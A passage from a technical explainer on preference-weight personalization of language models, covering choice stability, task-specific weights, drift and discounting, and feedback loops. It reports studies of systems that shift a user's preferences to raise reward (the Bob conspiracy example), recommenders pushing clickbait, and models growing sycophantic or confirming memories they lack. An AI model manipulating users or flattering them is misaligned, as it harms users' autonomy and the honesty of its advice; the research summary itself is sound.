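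A stronger test is to estimate the weights again from new choices. Nobody seems to have done this with the same people choosing between language-model responses on separate occasions. Shen and colleagues' stability test refitted weights to different subsets of simulated choices, so it couldn't detect change over time. Both kidney studies, however, refitted each person's model in every session, using 60 choices each time.

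In Boerstler and colleagues' main study, logistic regressions fitted to two sessions of the same person picked the same patient in 83% of all possible pairs. For simulated participants who followed a fixed rule without errors, the models agreed 89% of the time, so about 11 of the 17 points of disagreement could come from fitting a model to only 60 choices. Models of different people agreed 78% of the time, almost as often as two models of the same person. This comparison is slightly unfair because the models of different people used all their sessions, which made them less noisy. Still, one session may reveal little about how a person differs from others.

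Keswani and colleagues found that some people give noisy answers but have stable values. They split participants at the median twice, by how consistently each person answered repeated questions and by how similar each person's fitted models stayed. Fifty-five people were in the less consistent half for answers but the more stable half for models. Averaging over many choices works for them. Another 153 people were in the less stable half on both measures, and models trained on their choices had an error rate 16 percentage points higher than models of the 147 people in the more stable half on both.

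### Weights that depend on the task

A user can also look inconsistent because one set of weights covers several tasks. Suppose someone's weights on conciseness and warmth are (2, 0) for work emails and (0, 2) for condolence letters. Given a pair with d = (1, −1), they pick the more concise response 88% of the time for work emails and 12% for condolence letters. Weights fitted to an equal mix of both tasks predict 50%, as if the user didn't care.

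*Preference Orchestrator* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) predicts the weights from the prompt. It scores the chosen response in each existing human comparison with several reward models. A softmax turns these scores into target weights that add up to one, and a small network called an adapter learns to predict the targets from the prompt alone. The adapter can then supply weights for a new prompt without asking the user.

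They tested this by training a 7-billion-parameter model on the weighted rewards, rather than by steering a frozen one. GPT-4o judged the results.

| Test | Equal weights for every prompt | Weights predicted from the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, win rate | 41.4% | 47.3% |
| Arena-Hard, win rate | 44.2% | 63.5% |
| MT-Bench, score out of 10 | 7.20 | 7.93 |

The gain on Arena-Hard is partly due to a weak baseline, since standard reinforcement learning (PPO) reached 55.3%. In another experiment, the language model received the weights in its prompt. Training it with the adapter's weights instead of random ones raised its harmlessness score from 0.03 to 0.47 and its humor score from 0.65 to 1.03, while its helpfulness score fell from 1.31 to 1.28. All these scores come from tests with equal weights, so they show that the adapter improved training but don't show whether it picks better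 weights for each prompt.

The adapter's targets are also questionable because they ignore the rejected response. Suppose the chosen response scores 2 on conciseness and 1 on warmth, and the rejected one scores 2 and 0. Only warmth could have decided the choice, but a softmax of the chosen response's scores gives conciseness 73% of the weight. The supporting theorem also has a gap. As printed, it gives lower bounds on how far fixed and predicted weights fall short of the best result, which can't show that the shortfall is small.

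More importantly for personalization, the adapter gives everyone who sends the same prompt the same weights. A developer could combine the two ideas by adding a task adjustment to the user's general weights:

w = w_user + v_task

The adjustment can start at the average for all users and change as this user makes choices on the task. It needs a strong penalty, because 15 comparisons spread over three tasks leave only five per task.

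For some prompts, it may be best not to personalize at all. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* gives the example of a user who once asked for explanations suited to their profession and now wants a general overview. In its main study, 87 people compared answers written with and without stored facts about them. When the models were told to use these facts where relevant, people preferred the personalized answer 39% of the time and the unpersonalized one 42%, with the rest ties. When the models were told to use the facts whenever possible, the figures were 35% and 49%. Results also differed by model. With the "where relevant" instructions, people preferred Claude Opus 5's personalized answers by 48% to 37%, but preferred Gemini 3.1 Pro's unpersonalized answers by 60% to 31%. Facts in a prompt are not preference weights, but weights learned on one task could similarly affect answers on another task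 where they don't apply.

### Change over months

The kidney studies and the test of ChatGPT answers cover two weeks at most, so we can't tell from them how quickly preferences for language-model answers change over months. Keswani and colleagues found that a person's session models agreed slightly less the further apart the sessions were (correlation −0.12). In three of four tests, prediction errors for the 153 people who were unstable on both measures also grew with the number of questions since training.

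To check whether users' preferences have changed, a developer should repeat comparisons after short and long gaps and measure how often users give the same answer. Low agreement after the long gap alone could come from random answering. Ghafouri and colleagues cite a 1964 study by the political scientist Philip Converse, in which people asked about several political issues months apart gave essentially random answers. If users agree with their earlier answers 68% of the time after three days and 60% after six months, the eight-point drop is the evidence of change. An 80% chance of detecting a drop of that size requires about 560 repeated comparisons at each interval, so the developer has to pool data from many users.

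The usual remedy for drift is to give old choices less weight. In logistic regression, this means multiplying each choice's log-probability by a factor that shrinks with age. Suppose a user makes two choices a week and the factor halves every ten weeks. However long they use the system, the total weight of their choices will never exceed that of about 30 new ones.

Discounting can also make noise look like a change in preference. If the user made the four choices in the running example in order, and each counts half as much as the next, Drift's sum becomes (0.5, 1.125) and the weights change from (0.80, 0.60) to (0.41, 0.91). Warmth now has more than twice the weight of conciseness, mostly because of the last choice, so if that choice was a slip, the discount has made the weights less accurate.

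Even a steady trend can be misleading. In Keswani and colleagues' study, people who answered consistently came to rely on fewer features over the sessions. They may have worked out what mattered to them, or they may have been tired and taken shortcuts. The researchers can't tell which from the choices alone, so they suggest also asking people for their reasons.

### When the system shapes the evidence

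A personalized system can make its own weights look right. If it writes only terse answers, the user never sees a long one and can't show that they would sometimes prefer it. With true pairwise comparisons, this mainly makes the estimate less certain, because the pairs no longer differ much in length. The problem is worse if the system treats silence as approval, for example by counting every terse answer the user accepts as a win over the frozen model's usual answer, with d = (1, 0). After three such answers, the running example's sum of (4, 3) becomes (7, 3), and Drift's weights become (0.92, 0.39). The next answers will be even terser, although the user hasn't compared any answers.

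The user may also change. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models a person whose reward function depends on their current state of mind, which the system can alter. In one example, Bob dislikes conspiracy content and gives it a reward of −100, but seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who gives it +100. If the system adds up Bob's reactions as they occur, showing him the content loses 100 at the first step and gains 100 at each later one. The total reaches +100 by the third step, so a system that maximizes it would convert him.

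Sticking to Bob's original preferences doesn't solve the problem. If he was already a conspiracy theorist when it learned his preferences, the system would keep him one and even convert him back if he lost interest. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in. Learning his preferences again may not help, because by then he would ask for the same content.

The paper compares eight rules for deciding which of a person's changing preferences should count, and finds that each either rewards unwanted influence or is too cautious. It proposes acting only if the person would prefer the result to inaction in every state of mind they could reach. In Bob's case, this rule permits only inaction.

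Drift and PReF don't optimize over weeks of interaction, so they have no direct incentive to change a user. But short-sighted systems can still cause harm. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, a recommender that optimizes only one step ahead keeps offering clickbait because it doesn't account for the user's later loss of trust. Weights that are never updated can also cause a mild form of lock-in, because the model is still steered toward what the user wanted when they made their first choices.

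### Personalization and flattery

The best-documented side effect is sycophancy, meaning agreement that the situation doesn't justify. For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) collected two weeks of real chatbot use from 38 students. They asked five models for advice on personal conflicts, with and without this context, and had a language model judge whether the answers were too agreeable. A memory profile of the user raised agreement by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT 4.1 Mini, but made no significant difference for Llama 4 Scout or GPT 5.1.

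In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) count agreement as a failure only when the model should have corrected or questioned the user. They wrote 3,298 messages to tempt models into such agreement, each aimed at an invented persona, and tested 14 models on them. Placing the matching profile directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points. A past conversation with a different persona also raised it, so the model's knowledge of this user's beliefs is not the only cause. *OP-Bench* (2026) adds a failure specific to stored profiles, in which a model confirms memories it doesn't have.

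These studies put personal information in the prompt, and none steered a model with preference weights. Weights contain less information about a user's opinions, but they could still reward flattery if the user's choices do. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found only a weak tendency to favor flattery in three datasets of human choices. In Chatbot Arena, the preferred response was the more agreeable one in 28% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 20%, and the rest were ties. The gap was similar in a dataset of crowdworkers' choices but only 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which covers five countries. For moral or interpersonal claims that the grader considered invalid, agreement had a 23-point advantage in Chatbot Arena and a 2-point disadvantage in Community Alignment. Whether a user's weights favor flattery may therefore depend on who the user is and how the system asks about their preferences.

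### What each remedy costs

| Remedy | Best suited to | Main cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating old questions | Telling noise from change | The user rereads two responses | Too few repeats to judge one user |
| Discounting old choices | Gradual change | Fewer choices count | Magnifies a recent slip |
| Separate weights per task | Different wishes for different tasks | More comparisons for each task | Poor estimates for rare tasks |
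| Some unpersonalized output | Feedback loops | Some answers suit the user less | Detects problems slowly |
| Weights the user can see and edit | Sudden change, unwanted flattery | The user's attention | Depends on clear labels |

Ghafouri and colleagues concede that repeating every question would be too expensive, and suggest repeating small subsets. Repeating one comparison in ten might be enough when the developer pools the results. Discarding inconsistent answers can bias the result. In PluriHarms, less consistent people gave harm ratings about 13 points lower, and removing the least consistent people changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. For a single user, discarding inconsistent answers would mostly remove close calls, which are the most informative about how the user trades one quality for another.

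To test whether the weights still help, the system could show the steered answer next to the frozen model's own answer, without labels, for one prompt in 20 and ask the user to choose. Someone who sends ten prompts a day would make about 15 comparisons a month, which is enough to notice if they usually prefer the frozen model's answers, but not to detect a small decline. If they do prefer them, the system should lower the guidance strength before it tries to work out which weight is wrong.

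Editing is the quickest remedy when the user knows what has changed. Wojtowicz and colleagues use a penalty to pull the fitted weights toward the user's corrections, just as a penalty can pull them toward the average of earlier users' weights. Suppose the user in the running example says that only warmth matters, which is recorded as (0, 1). With this as the only penalty, at a strength of 1, the fitted weights are (0.69, 1.13), so conciseness still counts. That is reasonable for a tentative correction. But if a user deliberately sets a weight to zero, the system should leave it there, as it would follow any other explicit request. Otherwise, flattery will gradually return for someone who turns it off but still picks flattering answers.
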